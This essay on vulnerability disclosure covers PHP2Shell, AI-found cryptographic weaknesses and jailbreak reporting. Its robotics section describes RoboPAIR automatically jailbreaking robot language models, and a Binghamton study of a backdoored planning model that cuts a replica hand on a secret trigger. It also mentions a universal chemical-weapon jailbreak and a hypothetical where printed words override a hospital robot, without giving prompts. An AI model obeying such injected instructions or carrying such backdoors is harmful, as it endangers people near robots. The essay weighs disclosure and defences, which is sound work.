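In December, Irei asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the response had been an overreaction. The small number of known attacks can't settle the question, because the flaws may have been hard to use, or the patches, firewalls and shutdowns may have stopped attackers. Stolen data can also take months to surface.

### OpenAI's five-stage proposal

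OpenAI already had a policy for reporting vulnerabilities to the makers of other people's software. On 21 October it proposed a wider process for critical flaws that reach many products at once, based on its experience with PHP. Zorz describes five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, judge its impact and build a fix. They also point advanced AI models at the fix to look for ways around it.
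2. Selected organisations prepare before the public knows. Distributors can rework the fix for older versions, web hosts can try out temporary measures, and security companies can write rules that block malicious traffic.
3. Responders bring in governments. For PHP these included the White House, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and international partners.
4. Once the plans are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
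5. After the patch ships, responders publish guidance and keep helping operators to install it.

Early access depends on whether an organisation protects others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Comparable organisations should face the same criteria, and the maintainers make the final decision. Each recipient gets only what its job requires. One might need network logs showing signs of an attack, while another might need working attack code.

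The group would reconsider the timetable if attackers began using the flaw, news of it leaked, a public patch gave it away, or a stalled repair increased the risk to users. The last condition covers cases like PHP's, where the problem went unrepaired for two years without any of the other events occurring. A deadline tied only to attacks or leaks would have let that delay continue.

The maintainers may have less authority in practice than on paper. OpenAI says it led the coalition behind the PHP response and that the maintainers led the fixes and the release. A company that finds the flaw, supplies the models that test the patch and has contacts in the White House can influence who hears first, even if a volunteer formally decides. OpenAI also has a commercial interest because it offers AI for security work. This doesn't make the proposal a bad one, but the maintainers should at least be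 able to refuse a recipient without losing OpenAI's help.

### Outside the circle

The PHP response put people in very different positions, even when they used the same software.

| Group | When it could act | What it had |
|---|---|---|
| PHP's security team | 11 August | Calif's report |
| Cloudflare and other partners | Before the release | Enough information to prepare protections |
| Chainguard | Before the release | The patch |
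| WordPress.com customers | No action needed | Protection from their web host |
| People running PHP 8.2 to 8.5 on their own servers | 21 October, 13:40 UTC | A patch to install themselves |
| People running PHP 8.1 or older | Not covered by that release | A difficult upgrade, or help from someone else |

Suppose a florist has a website on WordPress.com. On release day, Stewart (2026) told customers like her, in *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*, that they were already safe and did not need to do anything. Now suppose another florist's website runs on a server that her nephew set up five years ago, before he moved abroad. She may not know that her website uses PHP, let alone that it needs a patch.

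OpenAI's first criterion, a protective role, makes sense for the florist on WordPress.com. One web host can protect thousands of people who would never read a security notice, without telling them about the vulnerability. The criterion doesn't help the florist who runs her own server, because she has no host or security company acting for her, and no sensible embargo could include the millions of people like her.

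The second criterion favours organisations that need longer to act. On need alone, people with old versions would be among the first told. Digital Matters' *PHP2Shell* (2026) describes sites on PHP 8.1 and older as the hardest to protect. Moving to a newer version can break the programs that run on it, so an owner may have to pay someone to rewrite them first. But these owners are scattered and mostly unknown, so the practical way to help them is through a distributor that adapts the fix. OpenAI lists this among its unanswered questions. Under the PHP Foundation's guide for volunteer maintainers, users of versions that a project still supports should get either a patched release or an explicit statement that they must upgrade, which is a reasonable minimum.

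Countries without a well-connected security agency do badly on the third criterion. An agency that has never been trusted with a secret has no record of keeping one. It may also have few staff and insecure systems, which would justify doubts about sharing information with it, but the country's hospitals and tax office run PHP too, so they are also at risk. A lab could pass the information through a regional body with a better record, or prepare a short notice to send every national agency at the moment of release.

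Telling governments early is also risky, because some of them attack computers. Early notice to one country's officials could give its hackers several weeks to use a flaw that other countries can't yet repair. It is a lot to ask PHP's volunteers to judge which governments to trust. A lab can reduce the danger by telling a government when the release is coming and how severe the flaw is, but withholding the working attack unless the government's defenders need the code for testing.

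The hour of release affects people differently depending on where they live. PHP's patch came out at 9:40 in the morning in New York, when most American administrators were at work or about to be, but it was 19:10 in Delhi and 22:40 in Tokyo. The leak had forced PHP's maintainers to hurry. A lab that plans a release can't choose an hour that suits everyone, but it can avoid always choosing the same country's office hours.

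### The price of another recipient

Each additional recipient can protect more people but might also leak the vulnerability. If every recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is about 10% with 10 recipients and 63% with 100. Leaks are unlikely to be independent, since a tempting rumour can make several people talk at once, but the chance would probably still rise quickly.

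Including a recipient reduces the expected number of attacks if

people it protects × reduction in each person's risk > increase in the chance of a leak × people left outside × increase in their risk after a leak.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a web host can reduce each of its sites' chance of a break-in by one percentage point if a lab tells it about a vulnerability early. Telling the host raises the chance of a leak by one percentage point, and a leak would raise the chance of a break-in by half a percentage point for 50 million sites whose operators have not been told. Telling the host would therefore cause an expected 0.01 × 50,000,000 × 0.005 = 2,500 break-ins. A host with a million sites would prevent 10,000, so the lab should tell it. The same is true of any host with more than 250,000 sites.

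The calculation therefore favours large companies, although a small host's customer has just as much to lose. Over many disclosures, customers may learn that the big hosts are always ready first and move to them. The lab can reduce this disadvantage by giving small hosts limited information rather than none. A host that knows a security release is coming on Thursday can keep its staff at work that afternoon without knowing what the flaw is.

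The October leaks also show that a list of trusted recipients is a poor predictor of who will leak. Calif, which found the flaw, published its video by accident. The forum user did not know of any restriction. Chainguard released the fix deliberately, and its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of attacks justified doing so. ericlbarnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that the reports did not hold up and that releasing early was the wrong decision.

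Lorenc would have had a better argument if attackers had already been breaking into servers, because the embargo would then have done little except keep the fix from victims. But Chainguard's early release protected its own customers and exposed everyone who was still waiting. A recipient that believes an embargo has failed should ask the maintainers to release the fix to everyone at once. PHP's maintainers had already moved their release date once that week.

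### When unequal notice is fair

Telling others first is fair to a florist who runs her own server if it leaves her safer than if nobody had been told early. She may well be safer if early notice lets Cloudflare stop attacks from spreading, or lets a distributor find a fault in the patch before millions of people install it. Faulty patches are a danger. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator in a single week of November, and cites reporting that the rush to patch may be breaking things.

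The people affected by a vulnerability don't benefit from early disclosure when a recipient uses the information only for itself. Some security companies that receive early notice also sell protection, which gives them an advantage over rivals that don't receive it. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn't Security Research. It's Marketing Bullshit*, Space Rogue (2026) describes how the security company Semgrep had less than a day's notice in November and used it to add protections to its product and write to its customers. Other companies then published about six hours early, before the software's maker had released a patch. Space Rogue, who works for Semgrep, blames their desire for publicity and argues that embargoes depend on trust. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Fox (2026) makes a similar case for a process run by people and based on trust. Fox works for Red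 Hat, a software distributor that stands to gain from early notice.

Recipients of early notice keep quiet because of trust, but the people left out were never asked whether they trusted the arrangement. A lab could therefore require recipients to use the information only for protection, and require those that write detection rules to give away basic ones on release day. The lab would later publish a list of who was told early and why, omitting any names whose publication would endanger someone. Outsiders could then check whether similar organisations had been treated alike.

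People told last should not have to investigate for themselves. The lab and the software's maker owe them a plain instruction, a way to check whether it applies to them, something to do if they can't install the patch, and a second notice if the first patch proves incomplete, as PHP's did. According to the PHP Foundation's guide, automated tools rely on advisories to flag dangerous versions, so maintainers should publish one with the patch. The main installer for PHP packages also blocks versions that an advisory lists, which protects people who never read it.

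### Telling everyone a little

Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for vulnerabilities in widely used software, began a trial in July 2025 of telling the public early that a report exists. Within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, it announces the maker, the product, the date of the report and the date its 90-day deadline expires, but not the technical details. The main purpose is to alert companies that build on someone else's software, so that they are ready to pass the fix to their own users. The florist gets the same announcement as a large web host, although the host will make better use of it.

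Under that policy, the public would have known by about 18 August that someone had reported a vulnerability in PHP. Administrators could have planned for October, and owners of old versions would have had nine weeks to start upgrading, but attackers would have had the same nine weeks to look for the vulnerability. In October, two catalogue numbers were enough to start people looking. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues into working attacks, which makes traditional embargoes less effective and fast patching more important.

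A bare announcement is safer for a product with frequent security reports, since attackers learn little from one more. It is riskier when it implies that the flaw is unusually serious. The PHP Foundation's guide suggests a compromise in which maintainers may announce the date of a security release, but never the component, symptom or versions involved. For PHP, a few days' notice of that kind would have given small hosts time to arrange staff without giving attackers two months. PHP announced its November updates before releasing them, but one of the flaws was already public by then, so the announcement could reveal less.

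Anthropic also works to a 90-day default for vulnerabilities that its models find. After a patch appears, it normally waits about 45 more days before publishing technical details, compared with 30 at Project Zero. The extra time mostly helps people who patch slowly. In April 2026 Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of reports on flaws that nobody had yet patched. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Once the document is public, anyone can check that the hash matches it, so Anthropic can prove later what it knew and when. Nobody can work out the contents from the hash alone, so a site owner can't use it to learn which product to watch.

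Project Glasswing also affects who learns of a vulnerability first, because a company that can scan its own software with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model finds flaws before anyone reports them. Techzine contrasts Glasswing with OpenAI's collaboration with overworked open-source maintainers. But the PHP Foundation also scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, with help from Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security, so the difference is smaller than it looks. A small project without such a partner may still get neither the model nor early knowledge of its flaws.

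### Who does the repairs

Maintainers hear first, and then they do most of the work. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and paid contractors with limited time. Between the start of July and mid-October, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (Barron, 2026) attributes an influx of reports to the popularity of AI tools. The Foundation hired Scherzer on a short-term grant to help handle them.

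Six weeks later, Scherzer was uploading the emergency release at 6:30 in the morning after four hours' sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026). Ondřej Surý, a volunteer, prepared packages that people could install. The Foundation tells maintainers in its guide that they "do not owe anyone heroics" and may set their own timetable. The Foundation is right about what volunteers owe, but someone still has to protect the public when they are not working. By comparison, Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found.

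A lab that chooses to search for flaws in bulk creates both the workload and the time pressure for maintainers. One report takes a volunteer a few evenings, so 200 can fill a year, and maintainers know that the lab may publish when the deadline expires. The lab also often gains publicity or customers from the results. So although it didn't create the flaws, it owes the maintainers something, as do the businesses that have used PHP free of charge for decades.

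OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme partly meets this duty. According to its June announcement, *Patch the Planet* (2026), each project begins with a discussion of what the maintainers need. Engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits reproduce every finding, reassess its severity and remove duplicates before maintainers see the results. They then help write and test patches. Projects get access to OpenAI's tools and credits to run them. Maintainers decide which patches to accept and how to disclose the flaws.

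Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs, 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects from the first week. These figures measure what the engineers sent, so they don't show whether maintainers ended the week with less work. A better measure would be the number of serious flaws still unfixed after three months and the hours maintainers spent on them.

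PHP's history is the best reason to think that help with repairs matters as much as discovery. Its developers had noticed the memory problem in 2024 but lacked an agreed fix, enough people with the right knowledge, and proof that anyone could exploit it. Calif's report supplied the proof. The Foundation says it could not have put several people on the repair full time without its funding. It said this while appealing for sponsors, but it also blamed how the security team made decisions, which money alone would not have changed. The team has since begun moving to majority decisions.

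Help from a lab has its own risks. A project that relies on OpenAI's engineers may struggle if the programme ends, and a maintainer may find it hard to reject a patch from a company that is paying for the project's tools. Maintainers would be freer if labs gave money without conditions or let projects choose the engineers. In its proposals on collective cyberdefence, OpenAI partly accepts that labs should help, calling on frontier AI companies to provide "significant funding, training, and hands-on support", especially to defenders of critical infrastructure who lack resources.

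A lab's obligations should depend on how many vulnerabilities it finds and how much it can afford to spend. A doctoral student who reports one flaw should describe it clearly and answer questions. A company that scans thousands of projects should check each finding before sending it, offer a tested patch where it can, and agree with maintainers on how many reports they can handle at once. If it can't pay for that work, it should scan fewer projects, or start with those whose failure would hurt the most people.

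## Announcing a flaw while withholding the method

Project Zero's early announcements name a product and a date but leave out how the vulnerability works. A lab can divide a finding more finely. In the invented hospital case, where certain printed words override a robot's instructions, the lab could publish any of six parts of the finding separately.

| What the lab publishes | Affected people gain | Defenders gain | Attackers gain | Other scientists gain |
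|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | A reason to expect updates | Time to find staff and money | A reason to start looking | A problem to study, but nothing to check |
| Which systems have it | Knowing whether it concerns them | A list of machines to find | A target | A system to test |
| When it is dangerous | Situations to avoid | Knowing what to switch off first | Conditions to bring about | The limits of the claim |
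| How common it is | A sense of how much to worry | A basis for setting priorities | A sense of whether an attempt is worthwhile | A figure to compare with their own |
| How to defend against it | Something to do | A remedy | Clues to the weakness | A defence to improve |
| How to reproduce it | Almost nothing | A way to test the repair | The method | A way to check the claim |

A lab should usually withhold the exact words that mislead a hospital robot, because patients have no use for them and a prankster would need little else to mislead it. The hospital's technicians need the words to check that a repair works, but the lab can send the words to them privately. Other scientists lose the most when the method is withheld, because they can't tell whether the lab is right.

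The other five parts can together reveal the method. If the lab tells hospitals to keep the robot away from posters and out of the entrance hall, a reader can guess that the attack involves something the camera sees. Failure First rates the operational detail of a whole finding with a single number, which can't show when two sentences that are harmless separately reveal more together. Before publishing, the lab could give the announcement to a colleague who doesn't know the finding and see how much they can work out in an afternoon.

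### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep data private and to prove who sent it. For the average person, it protects bank logins, calls, chats and Wi-Fi, as Paoletto (2026) explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. If the mathematics behind a method is weak, fixing one program doesn't help, and everyone who relies on the method has to switch to another. Many organisations had already begun switching to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand future quantum computers.

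On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. In the joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published, the companies said several things about the weaknesses and their own plans:

- The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.
- They don't affect the post-quantum standards set by NIST, the US standards institute.
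- They are not an immediate threat to the public.
- Both companies will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, and critical systems sooner.

The companies withheld the names of the affected algorithms, the methods they used, and the exact dates of discovery. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that neither the companies nor the government had said whether the findings broke any standard completely or only weakened the assumptions behind it. The public therefore learned that a flaw existed and what to replace the old systems with, but learned very little about which systems had the flaw or when it would become dangerous.

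The companies told the US government about the weaknesses before the public. They say they did so "promptly", which outsiders can't check without the dates, and that they consulted officials on what to disclose and when. The public heard on 2 December, when the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive American systems to speed up their move. NSA (2026) describes the agency's work as covering both foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity, so an agency that intercepts messages knew about the weaknesses before the people whose messages might be exposed. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the NSA had known earlier still, and says that only people with access to classified information could answer.

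According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, three US agencies said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" on the same day that the NSA called for immediate acceleration of the transition to post-quantum cryptography. British officials confirmed the discovery and also saw no immediate threat. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies backed the American guidance in two sentences. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, collected reactions, including one from Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare. Prince said his company had received a briefing and couldn't share all the details. He told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of older public-key cryptography. He then withdrew that advice and told people to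 follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, found "not very clear".

At the end of November, Anthropic had also published theoretical results about lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Many readers confused these results with the secret discoveries, which concerned the older systems. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in the new standards. Soghoian thinks this statement referred only to the lattice work. On 5 December, the companies said that the lattice results and the secret discoveries were unrelated. They could have said so three days earlier without helping an attacker.

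*Prince* (Constantin, 2026) reports that bitcoin had fallen to a two-year low by 3 December. Bitcoin uses elliptic curves to prove who owns a coin, so owners had some reason to worry but no way of knowing how much. Johnson describes online fears that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from becoming vulnerable. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

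Within hours, experts had begun guessing at the missing names. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared what the NSA told operators to remove with what it would tolerate for a while, and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many websites use, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Matishak and Martin are more cautious, noting that the guidance doesn't call those algorithms broken and that none of them is approved for US national security systems anyway. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, observed that the vague rumours had become specific by the morning of 5 December, before the companies spoke.

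If Valsorda guessed correctly, withholding the names hid little from skilled attackers and mostly kept everyone else uncertain. If he was wrong, withholding them let a false account spread. The agencies may still have had a good reason to withhold them, since a confirmed target is more useful to an attacker than a guess. But they could hardly keep the names secret while telling operators which algorithms to remove first.

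### What an ordinary person could do

The NSA advises organisations to list the cryptography they depend on, assess the risk and replace the most urgent parts. A person with a phone and a bank account can't do any of this. Valsorda wrote mainly for engineers, and his only advice to everyone else was to make sure they can update things, which is sensible but was equally sensible in November.

Updates also don't protect what people have already sent. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in order to read it later. A rule associated with the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows when this matters. Data is at risk if

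years it must stay secret + years until its holder changes systems > years until someone can break the old system.

Suppose a patient's medical record should stay private for 40 years and the hospital needs 5 years to change its systems. The record is at risk if anyone can break the old encryption within 45 years. An announcement that a flaw is "not an immediate threat" could mean that a break is 2 years away or 50, so the patient can't tell whether to worry, and couldn't take the record back anyway. But the hospital can first move the records that must stay private longest, even without knowing which algorithm has the weakness.

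Withholding the names of the affected apps matters most to people whose secrets would put someone in danger if exposed. A journalist whose source would go to prison could stop using an affected app and meet in person, but only if they knew which apps to avoid. The companies could have told most other people that they only needed to install updates. This might have reduced response harm, which is similar to the harm to someone who sells their investments at the bottom of the market because of a rumour. Organisations can also overreact. Soghoian fears a rushed replacement without the years of planning and testing that went into correcting dates in old software before 2000, and warns that it could take important systems down.

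### HAWK, which nobody was using

Anthropic had handled an earlier discovery very differently. In July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Such a scheme can prove that a software update comes from its real maker. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed the research in about 60 hours. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Because key strength counts doublings, halving it reduces the number of steps needed to break a scheme to its square root, for example from 2¹²⁸ to about 2⁶⁴.

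HAWK was still a candidate under NIST evaluation, and no production system relied on it. The number of people exposed in the expected-injury calculation was therefore zero, so Anthropic had no users to warn and no patch to wait for. Anthropic published the attack in full, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

Full publication also let others check the claim. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that a complete attack of this kind is extremely easy to verify. The finder sends the code, and anyone can watch it recover keys from a weaker version of the scheme and sign messages with them. A result that only speeds up an existing attack is harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof of it, but human experts often still have to confirm that the proof states the right theorem.

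Publishing the attack most helped the people who would later have relied on HAWK. If Anthropic had kept the attack secret and NIST had approved HAWK, millions of devices might have needed a replacement a few years later. Willison (2026) quotes Green's view that there was no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is still choosing its new standards.

The contrast with December suggests that most of a lab's duty to withhold a method comes from people's reliance on the system. The comparison is imperfect because the secret discoveries may also be more serious, and the government had a say in what the companies disclosed. Two other results fit this explanation. In July, Anthropic also published a faster attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but only against a version with seven rounds of scrambling, while the standard version uses at least ten.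 The lattice results concerned standards that some systems already use, and Anthropic showed them to outside cryptographers and the government before publishing. People relied on AES and the new standards, but neither result had practical consequences for systems in use, so Anthropic could publish.

Even if a lab believes a candidate scheme hasn't been deployed, it needs to do two checks before it releases the code. It needs to check whether the method works against a similar scheme that people do use, and whether a company has put the candidate into a product early.

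### Language models that control robots

Two university teams have studied how someone could turn a robot's language model against the people around it. In October 2024, Alexander Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published RoboPAIR, a program that automatically searches for requests that get past a model's safeguards. They used it on a simulated self-driving system, a wheeled research robot and the Go2, a robot dog that the Chinese company Unitree sells to the public, and it often succeeded on every attempt. They explained how the program worked, and the university said it had told the companies before releasing the study.

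Shiqi Zhang, Adnan Siraj Rakin and colleagues at Binghamton University studied a different danger, in which someone tampers with the model before a robot company adopts it. *How AI can hijack robots to attack users* (Van Wonderen, 2026) describes their test. The tampered model planned a robot's tasks normally until it received a secret signal. The robot then cut a replica of a human hand instead of the apple it was supposed to cut.

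| | RoboPAIR | Binghamton |
|---|---|---|
| What the team tested | Existing systems, including a robot on sale | Models that the team had tampered with itself |
| What it released | The results and the attack program's design | The results and the type of tampering |
| Whom it told | The companies first, then the public | Robot developers in general, through papers and the press |
| Defence | A separate system five months later | A checking system, in a later paper |

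Only the Pennsylvania team had specific manufacturers to notify. The robot dog was already on sale, and an owner's neighbours were exposed whether or not they had heard of it. The Binghamton team had made its own faulty models, so its warning was for any company that takes a model from a supplier it has no reason to trust. The team could publish that warning, including the signal it used, without helping attackers much, because an attacker would choose a different signal. For the same reason, a robot company would gain little protection by blocking the team's signal.

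Both defences came after the attacks. The Pennsylvania researchers and their colleagues published RoboGuard in March 2025. In their tests, it cut the share of unsafe plans that robots carried out from 92% to below 2.5%. The Binghamton attack paper first appeared in April 2025, and the paper on its defence, PROTEA, in January 2026. When the university publicised the work that October, journalists could report the attack and the defence together. PROTEA uses a language model to check whether each step of a robot's plan serves the stated goal, and can link separate actions that might look harmless on their own. A company using it would also have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the checking model.

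A defence in a paper also doesn't protect a person standing next to a robot until the maker installs it, so patch uptake in the earlier calculation is zero on the day of publication. A lab that says it published a defence should therefore say whether anyone can use it yet. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) shows that a general remedy is still far off. Robey and colleagues now recommend three layers of protection: explicit rules for the model, safety checks at several stages, and training on examples of safe and unsafe actions. A chatbot can refuse to explain how to build a bomb in nearly every situation, but a robot has to take context into account, because pouring hot water is fine over a mug and dangerous over a hand.

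### Why jailbreak disclosure is broken

A researcher who finds a jailbreak often can't choose which parts to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe two bad options. The researcher can join a company's bounty programme and accept its secrecy terms, or post the jailbreak on social media before there is a fix.

Many researchers have no effective way to report a jailbreak to the company concerned. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks accept only selected participants, and most other companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google's chatbot lets users mark a single answer as unsafe, but the form has no place to describe a method that works across many questions. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon.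 He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that companies fail to respond partly because they fear lawsuits, in which a record of the report could help show negligence.

The secrecy terms can also keep a warning from rivals whose models have the same weakness, because a researcher who has signed an agreement with one company may not be free to tell the others. The public doesn't learn how often safeguards fail or how long repairs take. The company grades each report's severity by rules the researcher usually can't see, and it has a reason to grade low. Someone who has been refused a bounty, or who won't sign, may decide to publish everything.

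Companies can fairly reply that a universal jailbreak for weapons questions may help someone cause mass death, and that a researcher who promises to keep it quiet can misjudge which details are dangerous. Someone may also adapt a fixed jailbreak into one that works. These risks justify keeping the prompts and the model's harmful answers secret, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept, but they don't justify hiding that a jailbreak existed or how long it took to fix.

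Agreements between companies and researchers would let researchers describe their work in general terms once the company has fixed the problem or a reasonable period has passed, and would allow reports to governments and other affected companies. An independent clearinghouse would grade reports by a public standard, notify every affected company at once, and publish figures on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long each company takes to fix them. These figures would show chatbot users which companies fix problems quickly while revealing very little to attackers.

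Anthropic already does some of this for jailbreaks that help with hacking. Its programme for Claude Fable 5 is open to anyone, requires no secrecy agreement and lets researchers tell other companies, though it pays nothing and researchers must agree a publication date with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think government pressure explains the difference from the weapons programme better than the severity of the risk does. The difference could also reflect how dangerous the details are, since there is no equivalent of a software patch to protect people from a chemical weapon. That would be a reason to keep more of the method secret, but not to stop a researcher from telling another company.

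### What withholding costs

A lab that withholds its method asks people to trust its claim. In December, two companies that sell AI announced that their unreleased models had achieved something remarkable, and outsiders couldn't check. The companies' own early migration is some evidence that they are sincere, because it takes money and effort, but it doesn't show how serious the weaknesses are.

Cryptographers can sometimes prove that an attack works without explaining it. A sceptic creates a key and sends the lab only the public half. If the lab sends back a valid signature on a message the sceptic chose, it has shown that it can forge signatures for such a key. This test wouldn't work for a weakness that makes an attack easier but still impractical, and a successful test would confirm to attackers which system to target. For a robot, the lab could let independent experts watch the attack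 in private and publish their names and verdict. Soghoian wants something similar for the December findings. He argues that cryptographers should receive briefings and be free to discuss them. As he understands it, those who know the details have had to promise secrecy.

The details a lab publishes may be enough for a capable attacker to work out the method. An attacker who knows that an attack exists needn't fear spending a year on something impossible, and knowing the target narrows the search. Anthropic and OpenAI reply that other labs are advancing anyway, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time. They are also strengthening their models' safeguards so that customers can't use the models to develop new attacks on common cryptography. Those safeguards can't stop a foreign intelligence service that has its own models, so the companies' argument depends on defenders using the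 time well.

Secrecy can also protect the manufacturer instead of its customers. If a robot maker persuades a lab to say only that "some household robots" are affected, the maker avoids bad publicity while its customers keep the robot without knowing about the flaw. A lab should name the product unless the name would help attackers more than it helps owners. If the lab withholds the name, it should set a date to review that decision. If a maker asks for more secrecy, the lab can ask which attack the secrecy would prevent.

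When a government wants a method kept secret, the lab may lose control over what it discloses. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the agency was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptographic research and limits on what commercial users could do. Soghoian, citing Reuters, says the NSA had already shut down the labs' research. According to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026), the agency has disputed reports that it asked for a pause. A clearance could stop a researcher from warning the public even in general terms. Officials may know of dangers that a lab does not, so their advice deserves weight. But a lab that accepts such rules should first agree on who will tell the people affected, and by when.

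## When the maker does not fix the flaw

A lab that withholds a method is usually giving the maker time to fix the flaw, but some makers don't fix it. In 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre spent four months trying to get the Chinese robot company Unitree to fix a vulnerability, then published everything. The vulnerability let anyone within Bluetooth range take complete control of Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. A hijacked robot could then take over others nearby. An attacker could have spied on a household or made a robot move dangerously near people.

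### From first contact to publication

*Unitree Robot BLE Service Command Injection Analysis* (Makris and Finisterre, 2025) includes a log of the researchers' contact with Unitree. Makris found the vulnerability on 14 April, and Finisterre contacted the company on 14 May. The first email went to sales, marketing and human resources, among other addresses. Unitree mentioned a possible future bounty programme and set up a security address after two weeks. The researchers offered to demonstrate the problem in person or on a borrowed robot, but Unitree refused.

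In June the researchers also pressed Unitree about code it had borrowed from MIT, and Unitree asked for more time. On 20 July it acknowledged "known vulnerabilities" in the G1 but said fixes would "require full system iteration taking quarters or years". The researchers heard nothing after 25 July.

In July (the log doesn't give the day), Makris had meanwhile posted on X the encryption keys that protected the robots' wireless setup. On 20 September the researchers published a full explanation with working attack code. In a 29 September statement quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, Unitree said it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would release them soon. On 7 October AHA!, a hacker group that assigns numbers in the public vulnerability catalogue, noted in *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) that recent updates did not fix the problem.

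The researchers write in their summary that Unitree never acknowledged the problem or gave a timeline, but their log records an acknowledgement and a rough estimate. It also lists offers to demonstrate the attack but no complete written report, so it is unclear how much Unitree knew before September. The researchers should have sent a full report as soon as the security address existed, and kept the argument about MIT's code separate because owners had nothing to gain from it.

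The researchers should have changed their plan after Unitree's reply of 20 July, which said a repair might be years away and so weakened the case for waiting. Owners could already partly protect themselves by using an isolated Wi-Fi network and turning off Bluetooth, as Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, advised. The researchers could have published that advice in July and withheld the method. Instead, they released the keys first and the explanation two months later.

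### Were the keys and the code necessary?

Publishing the keys did almost nothing for owners, because every affected robot used the same ones and owners couldn't change them. But it gave attackers a part of the method, which they would otherwise have had to extract from a robot. A skilled attacker could have done that, as Makris had, but many people without that skill can copy a post.

Makris should not have released the keys when he did. The best argument for posting them is that it might have forced Unitree to act, but by the researchers' own account it didn't. They wrote that "Unitree did not care". They could have applied similar pressure by announcing that all the robots shared one set of keys. To prove later that they had the keys in July, they could have published a cryptographic hash, as Anthropic did for its unpatched findings.

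A working demonstration was more useful than a written claim because a company can't as easily dismiss a robot that shuts down on command. Unitree had called the findings "alleged", according to the log. But a demonstration doesn't have to be public. The researchers could have filmed it and given the code to Unitree and a few independent experts. They had already shared an app with testers in a password-protected file on 5 September, so they could limit who received it.

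Makris told IEEE Spectrum that they had published a simple attack that restarts a robot. The published tool was much more useful to an attacker than that, because it came with several ready-made commands, including one to open remote access, and let users supply their own.

Some owners could have used the code to protect their robots. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real". A university robotics team might have used the code to get into its robot and turn off the vulnerable feature, but a family or a police officer probably couldn't have. Publishing instructions for owners first and the code later, if at all, would have served more people. Six days after publication, AHA! recorded that attack code existed but did not record any attack on a stranger's robot.

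### The police robot

Makris was particularly worried about Nottinghamshire Police in England, who were testing a Go2. He told IEEE Spectrum that he and Finisterre had tried to contact the force and would have explained the vulnerability before publishing, but "they ignored us". The force's account isn't public.

According to the BBC's *Police test robot dog for potential UK rollout*, firearms officers were trying the robot for three months to see whether it could go into sieges and hostage situations in their place. It carried a loudspeaker and cameras for detecting people and weapons. In a real siege, an attacker who hijacked the robot could have watched the officers prepare or turned the robot around. AHA! warned that a hijacked robot could endanger its operators and bystanders. But the BBC describes training exercises, with operational use possible by 2026, so officers and trainers were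 exposed to these risks before any hostages were.

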